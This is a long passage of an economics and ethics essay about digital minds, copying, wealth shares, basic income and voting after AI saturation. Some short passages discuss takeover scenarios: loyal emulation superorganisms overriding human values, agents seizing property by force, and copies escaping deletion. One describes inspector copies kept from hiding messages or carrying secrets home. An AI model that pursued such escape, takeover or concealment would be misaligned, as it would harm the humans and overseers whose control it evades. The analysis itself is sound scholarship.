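Loyal copies might be able to enforce common rules on copying. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) predicted that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly die for the group's aims. He called these groups superorganisms and thought they could either solve the world's coordination problems or override human values.

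Superorganisms get much of their advantage from deleting workers freely. People work far better when they are fresh than when they are tired or bored. A superorganism could save an emulation at its best moment, run a new copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. If the worker's average output were 40% of its peak, this would multiply output on short tasks by two and a half. The superorganism could also try different training methods on a million copies, keep the best one and delete the rest. Emulations who cared about their own survival would try to escape such treatment.

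Shulman thought some people already hold views that would make them suitable. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might value a cause above their own lives, as some soldiers do. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity gain would let such a group outbid everyone else for machines.

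National laws might not stop superorganisms. Shulman expected an emulation economy to double every few weeks, so any country that allowed them could soon overpower those that didn't. It might also be more willing to fight. In his example, a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested people would be horrified by that loss, whereas a superorganism could replace its dead once it had built new hardware. Bostrom and Shulman add that a group spread over several countries could survive the actions of any one government. Threats to punish individual members wouldn't deter it, so the law might have to punish its creators or block its goals.

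The same loyalty could make common rules enforceable. A government could test one officer exhaustively, make a copy for every resident, and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short time at work, before its views could change. Shulman wrote that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny.

He also explained how two distrustful governments could share a police force. Each would contribute copies to joint teams, which would inspect both countries from inside a protected program whose code was open. The teams' messages would be public and too short to hide a secret message, and any member could report a violation. Both sides would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't carry military secrets home. As more governments joined, the arrangement could grow into a singleton.

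Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that teams and firms often achieve considerable loyalty, but nations achieve less and the world less still. He doubted that a mind's values are stored in a small file that can stay the same while the rest of the mind changes. As copies learn different jobs, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. A group that kept returning to one saved mind would avoid that problem but lose much of what its copies learned. The mind that was best on average might also be worse at each job than a specialist in it.

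He also thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. A copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. The superorganism would need courts anyway, to stop other lineages from stealing from it or enslaving its members. Hanson concluded that Shulman had shown, at most, that organizations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's.

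These objections make it less likely that a superorganism would take over a whole economy, with its many different jobs. They weaken the proposal for inspectors less, because a police force can give thousands of officers the same narrow task and doesn't need them to invent anything. Hidden flaws are a bigger problem for inspectors, since a flaw that compromised one would compromise all its copies. The technique is also easier to imagine with trained AI systems than with emulations, because developers already run many instances of one model and end them when their work is done.

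### What control could cost

Bostrom's main worry is that a singleton could turn out to be bad. When an ordinary state ruins its economy, people can leave, neighbours can intervene, and successful countries provide a model for reformers, but a singleton has no neighbours. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it last. Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders, but it would have to let them diverge from one another.

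Carlsmith has similar fears about any attempt to prevent dangerous competition. Governments might have to forbid creating certain kinds of mind and restrict reproduction, space travel, weapons and new technology. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He says supporters of central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it but may get tyranny, incompetence or a uniform world culture. Even a mild version could end learning and experiment by keeping out newcomers, as a guild might.

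He also questioned whether control on this scale is possible. People, firms, ideas and factions inside the government all compete, and the controllers can't simply shut all of it down. The officials who rise within a singleton may be those who want power for its own sake, which would recreate the original problem at the top. He thought the alternative might still have some worth, because power-maximising agents would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and such intelligence might bring consciousness with it. He concluded that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on such agents, despite the dangers of control.

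In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson and Hughes (2007) disagreed about whether limits on copying could be humane. James Hughes, a bioethicist, saw nothing strange in such limits, because societies already balance reproductive freedom against other rights. He proposed labour laws for emulations, such as a 50-hour week and a rule that they spend at least 30% of their computing time on something other than paid work. He argued that these laws would make copying less profitable, just as schooling laws once turned children from cheap labour into an expense.

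Hanson replied that wages could stay far above the cost of a copy only if the law prevented most potential copies from existing. The wage formula for farming societies implies that holding the wage at $4 instead of $1 could cut the number of workers to one sixteenth. Hanson thinks a life worth living is good, so he counts the lives prevented as a loss, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes answered that only beings who exist have rights.

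They also differed over enforcement. Hanson expected population controls far harsher than China's at the time, because stricter limits make evasion more profitable. If an agent costs $1 a day to run, an employer who uses a hidden copy saves ten cents a day when the legal wage is $1.10, and $3 when it is $4. Hanson told Gizmodo that a jurisdiction with a high minimum wage would also become less competitive. Worldwide rules would remove that problem, but hidden copies would still be profitable.

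### Membership instead of limits

In 1994, Hanson advised taxing copies instead of forbidding them, and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose from the change. He warned that a ban would only postpone the technology. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so when the ban failed, billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations could appear almost at once and take nearly every job. The transition would then be more sudden and more unequal than if it had started early.

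Hanson wanted emulations to live among ordinary people and use the same banks, courts and markets, because he thought this would help keep the peace. As an analogy, he considered why short people don't rise up and kill everyone tall. They would have to coordinate first, some of their best friends are tall, and they would have reason to fear that another group, such as blond people, might be attacked next. Slaves and segregated minorities have rebelled much more often. Hanson therefore advised against taxing emulations especially heavily, banishing them to space, or treating them as property.

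Caplan thought this expected too much sympathy from humans. He wrote on Econlib that neither most people nor their legal systems would see emulations as human. Hanson's comparison also depends on short people being unable to coordinate. A million copies of one mind could coordinate much more easily, and if Shulman is right about superorganisms, they wouldn't worry about losing some copies. Hanson's doubts about large-scale loyalty therefore also support his hopes for peace.

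Even if membership prevents a revolt, the human share could still decline gradually, because digital citizens with secure property can save and buy land like anyone else. Common rules could combine membership with a tax moderate enough that digital citizens would not prefer to rebel.

### Limits that come late

People may not agree to limit copying until they have felt its effects, and by then they would own a smaller share of wealth. If they began with half of all wealth and theirs grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the rest, a rule that froze ownership after a century would leave them with 27%. To recover what they had lost, they would need the new owners' consent or a war against them.

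The new owners might want limits for their own reasons. When wages barely cover running costs, a lineage that falls slightly behind can lose everything, so each has to try risky changes to its members' minds before a rival does. Shulman thought emulations would probably try to create a singleton to escape this pressure. But they would write the rules to suit themselves, and competition might already have given them values that people today would find inhuman. Assadi makes the same point about choosing the future late, since those who choose will be products of the competition they are ending. Shulman therefore wanted people to select and test the earliest emulations carefully, so that whatever coalition they later formed would keep more human values.

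Agreement may also be easier while people are prosperous. Assadi cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that rich people have less reason to fight because an additional dollar means less to them. If copying has pushed most agents to subsistence, an agent may need an additional dollar to keep running.

Saturation would make new power stations and chip factories easier for inspectors to spot, because so few would be built. But existing hardware could run more copies whenever software became more efficient, so counting machines would not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman want institutions that can regulate dangerous AI to be in place early in the transition or before it starts. This need not conflict with Hanson's warning about delay, since governments can build an inspection system without holding back the technology.

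Limits on copying would be much harder to impose once space colonization had begun. Shulman thought that once emulations had spread among the stars, it would be too late to form a singleton. A report of illegal copying near the closest star would take more than four years to reach Earth, and a reply would take just as long. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through more than 8,000 years before the reply arrived. Inspectors with authority to act on the spot would avoid the delay, but they would have to travel with the colonists, so governments would need to agree on the rules before the first ships left.

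## Does copying move wealth, or only head counts?

Limits on copying protect human property only if copying threatens it. Hanson's forecast of decline and the picture of rich human landlords both start with a large population of badly paid digital workers. They differ on whether lineages of these workers gradually acquire what humans own. This question is easiest to answer for an economy that has stopped growing, because nobody there can gain property unless somebody else gives it up.

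### An economy with fixed output

The figures in this example are invented. An economy produces 1,000 units a year after replacing whatever wears out, and can't produce more. Owners of assets receive 600 units, and digital workers receive 400 in wages. The 100 humans don't work or copy themselves. They own half the assets, which brings each human 3 units a year. Copy lineages own the other half through common funds and spend the income on things other than extra copies.

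Copying has already pushed wages down to the subsistence cost. If that cost is 0.4 units a year per worker, the wage bill supports 1,000 workers. Suppose better software halves the cost and the wage bill stays the same.

| | Subsistence cost 0.4 | Subsistence cost 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital workers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Human population share | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Human wealth share | 50% | 50% |
| Income per human | 3 | 3 |

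After ten halvings, there would be about a million workers, and humans would be roughly 0.01% of the population. Each human would still receive 3 units a year.

The lineages could also add copies without any new technology, by spending their funds' income on members who have no job. At a cost of 0.2 each, 300 units of income would support another 1,500 agents and reduce humans to 2.8% of the population. Once the lineages are spending all their income this way, and if the number of humans stays constant, the human share of the population falls further only if agents get cheaper or acquire resources from others.

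The weakest assumption is that the wage bill stays at 400. In the wage formula for farming societies, setting α at 0.6 gives owners 60% of output. Halving the subsistence cost would then raise the number of workers about 3.2-fold and output by 59%, so the economy would still have grown. Humans would be 3.1% of the population, but each would receive about 4.8 units instead of 3.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect labour's share to shrink instead. In their framework, hardware and the instructions for operating it are complements, so more of one is little use without more of the other. Once AI can supply the instructions for every essential task, hardware becomes the bottleneck and its share of income rises towards 100%. If the wage bill in the example fell to 200 when the subsistence cost halved, there would still be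 1,000 workers, and human income would rise from 300 to 400.

They also treat income that belongs to autonomous AI like income that belongs to foreigners. If AI owns half the capital, humans lose half the income from it, whether the owner is one AI or a billion copies.

### What an extra copy earns

Workers on a subsistence wage can't save, so 2,000 of them can't buy more land than 1,000 could. If copying moves wealth, it must be by enriching whoever pays for the copies.

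Suppose a machine that runs one agent costs $1,000, its power and repairs cost $250 a year, and land earns investors 5%. At a wage of $400 a year, the machine earns its owner $150, a return of 15%. Other investors then build more machines, and the extra workers push the wage down until it reaches $300, where the return is $50, or 5%, the same as land. Economists call this free entry. At that wage, $1 million earns $50,000 a year whether it is spent on land or on 1,000 machines. The machine owner therefore has 1,000 more workers than the landowner, but their fortunes grow at the same rate if they save equally.

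Free entry requires that rivals can offer equally good copies. Hanson compared trained emulations to software, which firms often sell for much more than the cost of making another copy in order to recover development costs. He expected some families of copies to control the price by deciding centrally how many to make. Such a family would earn more than the market return by making fewer copies than it could.

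A lineage with lower running costs can also earn an unusual profit. In the fixed-output economy, suppose one lineage learns to run each member for 0.18 units a year while everyone else needs 0.2. If it filled all 2,000 jobs at the old wage, it would have 40 units a year to spare. At a return of 5%, all the assets are worth 12,000 units, so the lineage could buy a third of one percent of them each year if their owners were willing to sell. The profit would end when competitors learned the technique, but the lineage would keep the assets it had bought. If a developer owned the lineage, the profit would go to the developer.

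Some lineages might want copies for their own sake. Hanson compared them to parents, who choose the expense of children over a richer life without them. A lineage with assets worth 1,000 units and an income of 50 can support 250 members who don't earn anything. If it supports 500, it must sell assets, and more of them each year as its income falls, until it has none left after about 14 years. Hanson therefore expected reckless copiers to lose out. Humans could be among the buyers of their land.

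### How fast a share can shrink

If copying brings no special return, human property can pass to digital owners in three ways. Humans may spend a larger share of their income than digital owners do, digital owners may earn higher returns, or law, gifts or force may transfer property to them. Transfers depend mostly on politics, but simple arithmetic shows how fast the other two could move property.

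Each human in the example owns assets worth 60 units and receives 3 units a year. Someone who spends 3.06 units in the first year has to sell 0.1% of those assets. If humans as a group keep selling 0.1% of their remaining assets each year, without buying any back, their share of wealth halves in about 693 years. If they sell 1% a year, which means each spends 3.6 units in the first year, it halves in about 69 years.

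| Part of holdings sold each year | Years for the human share to fall from 50% to 25% | Years to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,931 | about 39,100 |
| 0.1% | 693 | about 3,910 |
| 1% | 69 | 389 |

These periods assume that people spend less as they get poorer. Someone who keeps spending 3.06 units a year regardless of income goes bankrupt in about 80 years. They overspend by only 2% at first, but each sale reduces the next year's income, so the next sale has to be larger.

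A lower return has the same effect as higher spending. Stiglitz (2015), in *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals*, points out that rich investors may earn more because researching an investment costs the same however much they put into it. If good research costs 0.5 units a year, it takes 0.83% of one human's holdings. If all 100 humans pool their holdings in a common fund, the same research takes less than 0.01% of the fund. A copy lineage with a single treasury gets this saving automatically, while humans have to find managers they can trust, which Stiglitz notes has its own costs.

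Small investors can also be shut out of good investments. Trammell reports that private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. The biggest gains from private companies come while they are growing quickly, so this disadvantage might shrink after saturation. It wouldn't disappear, because a new company can still grow by taking customers from an old one.

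### Saving and patience

Stiglitz describes an economy in which families save part of their profits but none of their wages, which suits a world of subsistence workers. Leaving wages out, a family's wealth per member grows at the rate

s × r − n

where s is the fraction of profits it saves, r is the return on capital and n is the growth rate of its membership. Total wealth is wealth per member multiplied by the number of members, so the total grows at s × r and n drops out. A lineage that multiplies tenfold has a tenth as much property per member and the same amount altogether.

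*Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals* (Stiglitz, 1969) found that if all families save the same fraction and earn the same return, their relative wealth never changes. If one family always saves a little more than the rest, it eventually owns practically everything. After saturation, the saving rate s averages zero across all owners, because one owner can add to their property only when another sells, but the result about relative shares still holds.

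Other economists have asked why some families would save more. In 1928 Frank Ramsey predicted that differences in patience would eventually split people into two groups, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980) confirmed this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* for an economy in which nothing changes from year to year and nobody can go into debt. In that economy, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

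Suppose a lineage will wait a year for a reward that is 2% larger, while a human wants 3%. At a return of 2.5%, the lineage saves and the human sells assets to spend more. The lineage's savings add to the stock of capital until the return falls to 2%. At that return, the lineage maintains its wealth, but the human keeps selling assets until none are left.

Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, wherever the economy starts. Their proof treats time as continuous. In versions where households decide once per period, the capital stock can rise and fall forever, impatient households can keep regaining some of it, and in one example the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

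The theorem holds for any number of households, so a single patient human among 2,000 impatient copies would end up with all the capital. Impatient households in Becker's economy lose their capital but keep their wages. An impatient human would be worse off if copying had pushed wages below what a human body needs, because they couldn't live on wages after selling everything. Mitra and Sorger add that if people can also borrow against their future pay, everyone except the most patient household eventually consumes nothing.

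A special case of the theorem shows roughly how fast wealth would shift, though the theorem itself gives no date. Suppose owners live entirely on their property and each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. If humans discount the future by one percentage point a year more than the lineages do, the ratio of human to digital wealth halves about every 69 years. In his later work on preferences, Hanson attributed a discount of 2 to 3% a year to sexual reproduction. If humans kept that discount and copy lineages lost it, the ratio would halve every 23 to 35 years. Saturation could last far longer than these halving times, so this is a serious argument for displacement.

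However, patience here is measured in calendar time. An agent that runs at 100 times human speed and discounts the future by 0.1% per subjective year discounts it by about 10% per calendar year, which makes it less patient than an ordinary human. In 1994, Hanson noted that interest rates would seem low to fast emulations and give them less reason to invest. He added that if they could also build up wealth faster, market rates might rise to match their speed, which would tempt slower people to save. After saturation, nobody can build up total wealth faster, so speed would mainly make an agent want to spend sooner. The most patient owners might be slow minds, or funds that follow a fixed rule instead of anyone's desire to spend.

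Humans can use such rules too. Trammell mentions family trusts that give heirs an income without the right to spend the capital quickly, and "fee tails", which made it easier to keep land in a family until most Western countries abolished them one or two centuries ago. The theorem assumes owners are free to sell. If humans put their land into trusts that could never sell it, their descendants' impatience wouldn't matter while the trusts lasted.

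The wrong legal rule could do the opposite. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell thinks this minimum would matter little in a fully automated economy, because interest rates would be many times higher. But after saturation, interest rates might be very low. A foundation that earned 2% and spent 5% would lose half its wealth in about 23 years.

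Low interest rates would also make it harder for people to refuse to sell. Land that yields 3 units a year is worth 60 when investors accept a 5% return, but 3,000 if very patient lineages accept 0.1%. At that higher price, its owner could at first double their income by selling 0.1% of the land each year.

Economists have found conditions under which impatient people keep some wealth, for instance if they enjoy owning it or if people become less patient as they get richer. Human landowners may well enjoy owning their land, since many families keep a farm or a house they could sell for more than it is worth to them as an investment.

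### Sharing a fixed stock of land

Becker's households all own something that savers can produce more of. Savers can't produce more land or energy sites, and Korinek (2018) builds a model around them in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. The model treats humans and machines alike, as agents that work, use up resources, and multiply when they have more than they need to survive.

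The economy can settle into many steady states, depending on who owns the land. At one extreme, humans own all of it and receive all the rent, while machines earn only their upkeep. Korinek calls these machines "emancipated but broke". At the other extreme, machines own everything and produce only for one another, which contradicts the common idea that an economy needs human customers. Between these extremes, humans and machines each own some of the land.

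Humans who own all the land don't always gain by letting machines work on it. If owners receive 60% of output, they gain only when a machine produces more than 2.5 times as much as a human for each unit of upkeep, because a less productive machine uses more than it adds to output. Above that threshold, the land supports more humans with machines than without them.

Korinek's forecast for the long run is much gloomier. As machines continue to improve, human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

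- Machines have no property rights, so humans keep all the rent.
- Machines have no use for the land and other fixed resources that human goods require.
- Human labour remains essential for something machines need.

These exceptions don't include shared ownership. But in his simplest case, with one good and one fixed resource, land, humans who kept half the land would receive half of a growing rent, and their numbers wouldn't fall. The forecast therefore seems to depend on machines acquiring more and more of the land.

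In a talk later that year, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) lists ways this could happen. Machines could start with property, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient. Outside the market, they could use superior intelligence to extract payments, or take what they want by force. He doesn't list greater numbers as a separate cause.

### Children, copies and estates

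Models of human inheritance also separate the size of a family from the size of its fortune. Cowell (2026), in *Demographic Change and Intergenerational Wealth Transmission*, considers a population of constant size in which some couples have one child and others have several. In the simplest version, if the children live on inherited wealth, each child's wealth is

(2β / k) × the wealth of each parent

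where k is the number of children and β combines the return on savings with the parents' wish to leave a bequest. If β is 1, an only child ends up twice as rich as each parent was. However many children there are, together they have the same total, so a group of families can't gain or lose wealth merely by having more children.

Family size does affect how equally people share the total. Cowell simulated China's one-child policy together with the rise in life expectancy. In the long run, the richest 1%'s share of lifetime wealth rose from 1.3% to 10%, because only children inherited undivided fortunes. Longer lives partly offset this. *Condorcet was wrong, Pareto was right* (Cowell and Van de Gaer, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with various inheritance rules and marriage patterns. A human minority that had few children might keep its half of the world's wealth while a few heirs came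 to own most of that half.

Adding heirs reduces each one's inheritance only if there is an estate to divide. N-IUSSP's *More siblings less wealth in today's Germany* reports that additional siblings reduce a person's wealth most in rich families. Among people whose parents were in the poorest tenth, the number of siblings made no further difference. The same would be true of subsistence workers, because a lineage with no property loses no inheritance by making another copy.

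Hanson's contract lawyer kept all her possessions and her copy started with none, which is an extreme inheritance rule. Human families have often done something similar when land ran short. Settlers in seventeenth-century New England divided their land equally while they had plenty. By the time Alexis de Tocqueville described Massachusetts in 1835, the eldest son usually took the farm and his brothers left to find land elsewhere, although the law no longer required it.

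*The evolution of wealth transmission in human populations* (Augustins, Etienne and colleagues, 2014) simulated this kind of choice in a farming community with a fixed amount of land. Harvests varied at random, lucky farmers bought land from unlucky ones, and richer farmers were more likely to have children. Children inherited their father's rule for dividing land, with small random changes. Over 50,000 generations, steady harvests favoured leaving most of the land to one heir, because heirs with small plots were often too poor to have children. When harvests were very uneven, some families became rich enough to leave several heirs with adequate plots, so a more equal division spread.

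In that community, a family that lost its land also tended to die out. Digital copying breaks this connection, because lenders will finance copies of an agent that owns nothing. A lineage can therefore be very large and still have almost no wealth. Trammell likewise expects a fully automated economy to belong to owners who start rich, save patiently, invest for long-run growth and commit themselves to doing so, rather than to groups with high birth rates.

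### Where the fixed-output model could mislead

Keeping wages at subsistence protects the human share of wealth in the model because it leaves the workers no money to buy assets. If common rules kept wages higher, as some opponents of unlimited copying want, digital workers could save. The result might resemble another version of Stiglitz's model, in which every family saves the same fraction of its wages and profits. If families also earn the same wages and returns and grow at the same rate, wealth per head becomes equal, whatever the starting point. With 100 humans and 2,000 digital workers, the human share of wealth would fall from 50% to 4.8%. If the humans earned no wages, it would fall further. Fewer copies would exist under such wage rules, but each could potentially buy land from humans.

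Taxes could also make a group's share of wealth follow its share of the population. In the version of the model where families save only from profits, even a slightly progressive tax on capital makes wealth per head converge. Trammell argues that if governments capped the ratio between the highest income and the median, groups with the highest birth rates could eventually dominate after all. These policies reduce inequality between people, but if the law counted every copy as a person, they would also reward a lineage for making copies.

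The example also values all assets as if they earned income at the same steady rate. Suppose half of what humans own is housing and farmland that digital agents don't want. If income from that half falls by 50% and income from the agents' energy sites rises by the same amount, human income drops from 300 to 225 and the human share of wealth from 50% to 37.5%, although nobody has sold anything.

Finally, the model assumes that property is secure, as do most published models. Collins makes this point in *Consumption and fitness* about Hansson and Stuart's work on the evolution of saving, which assumes that savers can protect their wealth and pass it on to their children. He suggests that violence may have been a significant obstacle to the evolution of saving. The danger for a human minority is that a large population could vote itself a share of the minority's property or take it by force.

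## Do greater numbers become claims on property?

Workers who can't afford land may still be able to vote themselves a share of its rent. A large digital population could also claim public benefits, persuade humans that it has the better moral claim to resources, or take property by force. Copies could gain in all these ways without saving more or investing better than humans.

### A basic income open to copies

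People without property will need another source of income if AI takes most jobs. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main proposals for sharing the gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The simplest is a universal basic income, a regular payment from taxes to each person, which requires the law to define who counts as a person. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital agents count, fast copying makes claims on such payments "effectively insatiable".

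Suppose a government can pay out 1,000 units a year. It pays 100 humans 10 units each, and a human needs 1 unit to survive. If N copies draw the same stipend, everyone receives

1,000 / (100 + N)

The stipend falls below 1 once there are more than 900 copies. Starting from 100, the number of copies passes 900 between the third doubling, to 800, and the fourth, to 1,600. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power in newly sold AI chips has, it would pass 900 in less than two and a half years. A human population growing by 1% a year would take about 230 years to dilute the stipend as much. Bostrom and Shulman therefore expect a universal safety net to require rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". Bostrom warned in 2004 that copying could bankrupt welfare programmes.

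The stipend would pay for more copies. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive could run 120 digital agents. If an agent's full running cost is 1/120 of a unit, a stipend of 0.59 units is about 70 times what the agent needs. A lender could finance copies that never work and take most of their stipends as repayment. Copying would stop only when there were 120,000 recipients and the stipend had fallen to 1/120 of a unit, less than 1% of what each human needed.

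Claims could grow even if the working population didn't. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to delete obsolete agents and run newer ones on the same hardware. An agent that could have lived for centuries but faces deletion after a year has a strong case for public support. If a government rescued 1,000 obsolete agents a year and the upkeep of each took 1/120 of a unit, their combined upkeep would use the whole budget of 1,000 units after 120 years.

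One reply is that fairness doesn't require equal payments. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others don't, and few people call this unfair discrimination. Humans could likewise receive more because they need more. The table compares equal stipends with stipends proportional to need, under which a human receives 120 times as much as a copy.

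| Copies | Human stipend if all are equal | Human stipend if proportional to need |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 800 | 1.1 | 9.4 |
| 1,600 | 0.59 | 8.8 |
| 108,000 | 0.009 | 1 |

Payment by need delays the crisis by about five years at 2.5-fold annual growth. The process then ends when the human stipend falls to 1, because a copy's stipend only just covers its own costs and nobody gains by making more copies to collect it. Humans keep enough to survive but lose nine tenths of their original payment. They would do worse if the government spent each unit where it would buy the most years of life. Shulman and Bostrom describe a choice between supporting a digital agent for a year and a human for a day. A government following this rule would give humans nothing while any digital agent lacked support.

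A fund for biological humans alone would avoid the problem, but it might be hard to defend. Hanson notes in his 1994 essay that if each copy counts separately, taxing emulations to benefit humans takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

### Votes from manufactured voters

People who own enough property don't need a stipend, but they may have to pay for other people's. Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary democratic principles would let a digital supermajority control transfer payments and property law. Bostrom and Shulman add that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate the creation of such minds or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

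Creating voters could be cheap. If an agent costs $1 a day to run, including the rent on its hardware, and the law requires 30 days' residence before voting, a million votes cost $30 million. The buyer could delete the agents the morning after the election. Opponents would have to create voters too, so elections would come to depend on who could afford the most copies. Humans who owned half of all wealth might keep up, at great expense, but they would lose if they had scruples about creating voters and their opponents didn't.

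In the economy with fixed output, owners of assets receive 600 units a year. Half of this goes to the 100 humans, who get 3 units each. Suppose 1,000 hostile digital workers use their majority to tax half of all income from assets and divide the revenue equally among everyone. Each human pays 1.5 units, gets back 0.27 and ends up with 1.77. With a million workers, each human would end up with 1.50, which is only 0.27 units less. Once the workers have a majority, as they already do at 1,000, the tax rate matters much more than further copying.

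The human share of wealth might not fall despite the loss. If everyone expected the tax to last and investors still wanted the same return, all assets would lose half their market value, and humans would still own 50% of what remained. The voters would hold the right to the revenue, which nobody could buy or sell. A selective tax would also reduce the human share. If the voters took 90% of the rent from human property and exempted the copy lineages' funds, human assets would fall from 6,000 units to 600, or about 9% of the total, even though the title deeds would not change.

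Trammell gives reasons to think human landlords would be tempting to tax. Taxes on machines discourage investment and drive it abroad, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the supply of land or move it. He also expects a democracy to redistribute more easily after full automation, because it would no longer have to reward hard work and because people regard inherited income as less deserved than wages. He is considering how poor humans could benefit, but a digital majority could use the same arguments against humans, whose income after saturation might come almost entirely from inherited land.

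### Agents that gain more from the same resources

Some humans might also give up property because they thought digital agents had a better claim to it. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose. A theory that aims only to maximise total well-being seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to such creatures. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the less insulting term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency.

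Low running costs are one way a digital agent could become a super-beneficiary. Fast hardware might also let it experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Engineers might build a mind that, unlike a human's, doesn't get bored with repeated pleasures. If well-being means getting what one wants, they could design an agent with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist.

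Shulman and Bostrom also list copying, but it belongs to a different argument. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* observes that a larger population can have more total well-being without getting more well-being from each unit of resources. A billion copies might have a stronger collective claim than one, but whether the next unit should go to a copy or a human depends on what each would gain from it.

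Most ethical theories don't require people to give everything to whoever would benefit most. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, which they think should appeal to both sides. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because a digital economy would be so rich.

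They don't explain how they reach 90%. Suppose well-being is zero at bare survival and rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in resources. Cutting the human share from 100% to 0.01% removes four of these steps. The smaller share is 90% as good only if the full share is forty steps above survival. The Sun's whole output, divided among ten billion people, is between fourteen and fifteen steps above the 100 watts that a human body uses. On that scale, the smaller share would be about 73% as good. The 90% becomes plausible if people stop benefiting from extra resources before they reach the full share, and less plausible if they find new ways to live well that take many more resources.

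Under this compromise, humans would own a tiny fraction of the world and still be extraordinarily rich. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a lower minimum of one quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, or 0.001% in total for ten billion people. After saturation, either arrangement works only if the fraction stays fixed. They consider keeping it fixed the harder problem, since the agents with 99.99% could later decide to take the rest.

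### Bonds, quotas and shared votes

Laws that protect a human minority might be unfair to digital agents. Shulman and Bostrom test such laws by asking whether people would accept them for humans in the same situation. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into babies, one every few minutes. Any country with a welfare system would have to restrict the machine's use, even if nobody were prejudiced against the babies.

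Bostrom and Shulman also propose two principles about moral status, meaning how much a being's interests count for its own sake. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination gives two beings the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination does the same for beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman stress that beings with equal status may still deserve different treatment.

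The first remedy is a bond that creators must post to cover the needs of whoever they create. If investments return 5%, a permanent bond for an agent that needs 1/120 of a unit a year costs one sixth of a unit, while a bond for a human who needs 1 unit a year costs 20 units. Requiring this bond of every creator would satisfy both principles, since its size would depend only on the new being's needs. It would keep the basic income solvent, but someone could make 120 copies for the same bond as one human child, so humans could still become a small minority of voters.

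Reproduction quotas would limit numbers directly, but it is hard to write one rule for both parents and copiers. A limit of ten offspring per decade would hardly affect human families, but it would let a population of digital agents grow elevenfold every ten years. Even a lifetime limit of two copies each would let the population keep growing, because the copies could start copying immediately and none would have to die. A quota that worked for both groups would have to allow a new member only when an old one died or left, which would restrict many human families too. Bostrom and Shulman think separate rules could be justified because copying is so much easier than having a child. The two principles permit this, as long as the rules differ because of the speed of reproduction and not because of a belief that digital lives matter less.

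Under the third remedy, people who copy themselves would share their voting power with their copies. In a population of 100 humans and ten lineages of 100 members each, humans have 9.1% of the votes if every member votes separately, and 90.9% if each lineage shares a single vote. Hanson thought large copy families could easily find someone to represent them in a legislature, which would be a convenient way to cast a joint vote.

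Shared votes are hardest to reconcile with the principle about origins. Two digital agents could be alike in every respect, yet one would have a full vote and the other a hundredth of one because it shared a vote with 99 copies. Identical twins each get a full vote, although they began as one embryo. Bostrom and Shulman allow such differences where there are overriding practical reasons, and they give illegal mass replication as an example. That reason is strong when someone has just made 99 copies to win an election, but much weaker after the copies have led separate lives for 40 years. A company could also avoid the rule by training new minds that weren't copies of anyone.

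Creators might instead build digital agents that want to protect human property. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a supermajority of contented agents who would uphold the arrangement and design their successors to do the same. They compare humans to minorities that people protect at some expense, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Many people would object to parents who engineered their children's loyalties before birth. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital agent some preferences, so there may be no neutral option. In later work, they caution that an agent's consent doesn't show it is well treated if someone designed it to consent.

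### Does owning capital protect people?

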